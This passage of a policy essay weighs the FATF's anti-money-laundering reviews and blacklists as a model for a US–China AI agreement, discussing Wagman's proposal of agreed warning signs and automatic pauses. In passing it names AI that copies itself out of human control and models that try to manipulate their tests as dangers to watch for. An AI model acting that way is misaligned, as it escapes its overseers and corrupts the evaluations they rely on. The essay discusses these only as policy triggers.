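China had been a party since 1991, but neither universal participation nor national reports prevented the breach. Countries also have to license imports and exports of these chemicals, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains, but the foam companies could buy them from illegal factories at home. Scientists could discover the breach because the air crossed borders and they needed nobody's permission to measure it. Training a model releases nothing comparable, so an AI inspectorate could not detect violations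 this way.

### How the FATF reaches countries that never joined

Financial regulators can't detect violations by sampling the air either. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the FATF in 1989 in response to drug money from the cocaine boom. The FATF wrote 40 Recommendations, which tell governments, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not binding under international law. Countries that are not FATF members commit to them through nine regional bodies organised like the FATF.

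Experts from other countries then review each country's performance. Since 2013, the reviews have tested both a country's laws and their results (Brown, *Intelligence back into FIUs*, 2026). The reviewers publish their findings, even about founding members. Italy's latest review, in April 2026, called for tougher measures (PYMNTS, *FAFT Wants Italy to Strengthen Money Laundering Protections*, 2026). The previous one had appeared ten years earlier.

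A country that does badly may go on the "grey list", which means increased monitoring and a plan it must complete to get off. The worst go on the "black list", and the FATF asks all countries to protect themselves, which can include restricting financial dealings with those listed. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years.

Most of the punishment for being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes from banks. A bank that handles payments from a listed country has to check them more closely or risk a fine from its own regulator, so it charges more or drops the customers. *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), published by RUSI, a London defence and security institute, says that grey-listing can deter investment and make banking with other economies more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied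 89 developing and emerging economies and estimated that a listed country's capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. However, countries often get listed when they have other problems that could also reduce inflows, and some earlier studies found little effect.

Pakistan, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rewrote its financial laws under this pressure, although no treaty obliged it to respect the grey list. It was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022 and completed 34 tasks to get off. During that time, its courts also convicted militant leaders whom the state had long been accused of protecting.

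### Compliance on paper

Countries have been better at passing laws against money laundering than at preventing it. In a 2022 report, the FATF found that countries had satisfactorily put 76% of its Recommendations into law or regulation, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly every country reviewed got one of the two lowest of four grades for how well its banks and other businesses prevented laundering.

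The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients verify who the owner is, as international standards require. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries, asking to form a company anonymously. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which the FATF and similar bodies had pressured for years, complied more often than firms in the rich countries that had written the standards.

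Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) calls the present system expensive and says it "seems far from effective", though it adds that effectiveness is hard to measure. After a conference of officials, banks and campaigners in October, GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) put compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and said that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, or therefore whether the total is falling. Ozone scientists could compare what governments reported with what was in the air, and they found the discrepancy. FATF reviewers mostly have to judge a country by its procedures and prosecutions. Reviewers of an AI agreement would be in a similar position wherever they lacked direct measurements, and a government could satisfy them with a new agency and a good statute while a secret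 project went ahead.

The lists also work badly against powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for rules on identifying companies' real owners, but did not grey-list it. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to. The penalty works because most countries need access to dollars and to large foreign banks, but the United States controls that access and cannot lose it.

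An AI version of the FATF could still be useful against smaller countries. Reviewers could check whether each government registers its large clusters and supervises companies that rent out chips. Chip makers and cloud companies would have to apply extra checks to customers in listed countries, or refuse them. This would put pressure on a country that wanted to host someone else's forbidden project, whether or not it had signed the agreement. The FATF now aims to review countries every six years, but AI reviews would have to be much more frequent because the limits have to tighten as methods improve.

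### Wagman's pact without trust

Others have suggested the FATF as a model for AI, including Shankar in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*. The most detailed recent case comes from Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Israel created that authority after the FATF blacklisted the country in 2000.

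In September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for slower development, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries can reach an agreement before they trust each other. In her view, each government will hold back only if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and they will not soon agree about surveillance, censorship or military uses. She would therefore limit the agreement to dangers that benefit neither country, such as AI that copies itself out of human control or helps someone cause a biological disaster.

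Wagman would also have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. When these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or stop specified kinds of work. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better strategy.

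In her May essay, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) borrows from finance the ideas of shared norms, duties for both governments and companies, reviews by independent experts, and consequences for those who fall short. Countries that complied would get market access and cooperation, while others would face escalating consequences. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a wider group such as the G20 to add pressure.

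Her claim that the financial system changed behaviour without decades of treaty ratification is correct. It matters in the United States because the Senate would have to ratify an AI treaty, which makes one a non-starter, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. But even without ratification, the FATF moved slowly. It published its first blacklist eleven years after it was founded and began grading results only in 2013.

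Wagman's example of cryptocurrency also shows that countries can adopt a rule without fully applying it. She writes that more than 120 countries have adopted the framework she helped to shape. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. In 2024 it reported that 97 of the 130 jurisdictions it had assessed (75%) still complied only partly or not at all.

She also rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control, because governments built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial equipment all over the world. This overstates the difference for now, because a frontier training run needs a large data centre, which inspectors can visit and which is easier to find than a payment hidden among millions of others. If better methods let developers train frontier models on a few dozen chips, policing AI would become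 much more like policing money, and the record of financial regulation suggests that many violations would go undetected.

A pact that makes cheating unprofitable on average suits harms that add up gradually. The financial system survives even though launderers get some money past the banks every day. Wagman's pact is meant to prevent events that must not happen even once, so it would need a much higher detection rate than the system she models it on. Harris says the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist.

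Some experts think even her limited pact is too much to attempt now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation over limits on AI models, and considers even shared red lines on issues like cyber operations too ambitious for the dialogue's next phase. Other countries could start on the common standards without waiting for the US or China. LaForge and Orr, in the proposal that PYMNTS summarises, want middle powers to share testing facilities and agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Reviewers would need one to compare companies or countries.

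Wagman's warning signs would be most useful if they triggered a pause automatically. The FATF's members decide by consensus at meetings three times a year. If an AI pact worked this way, four months could pass before members discussed a warning, and the accused government could block the decision. The Iran deal's snapback avoided both problems, and an AI pact could too if the pause started as soon as a developer crossed an agreed threshold and ending it required a vote.
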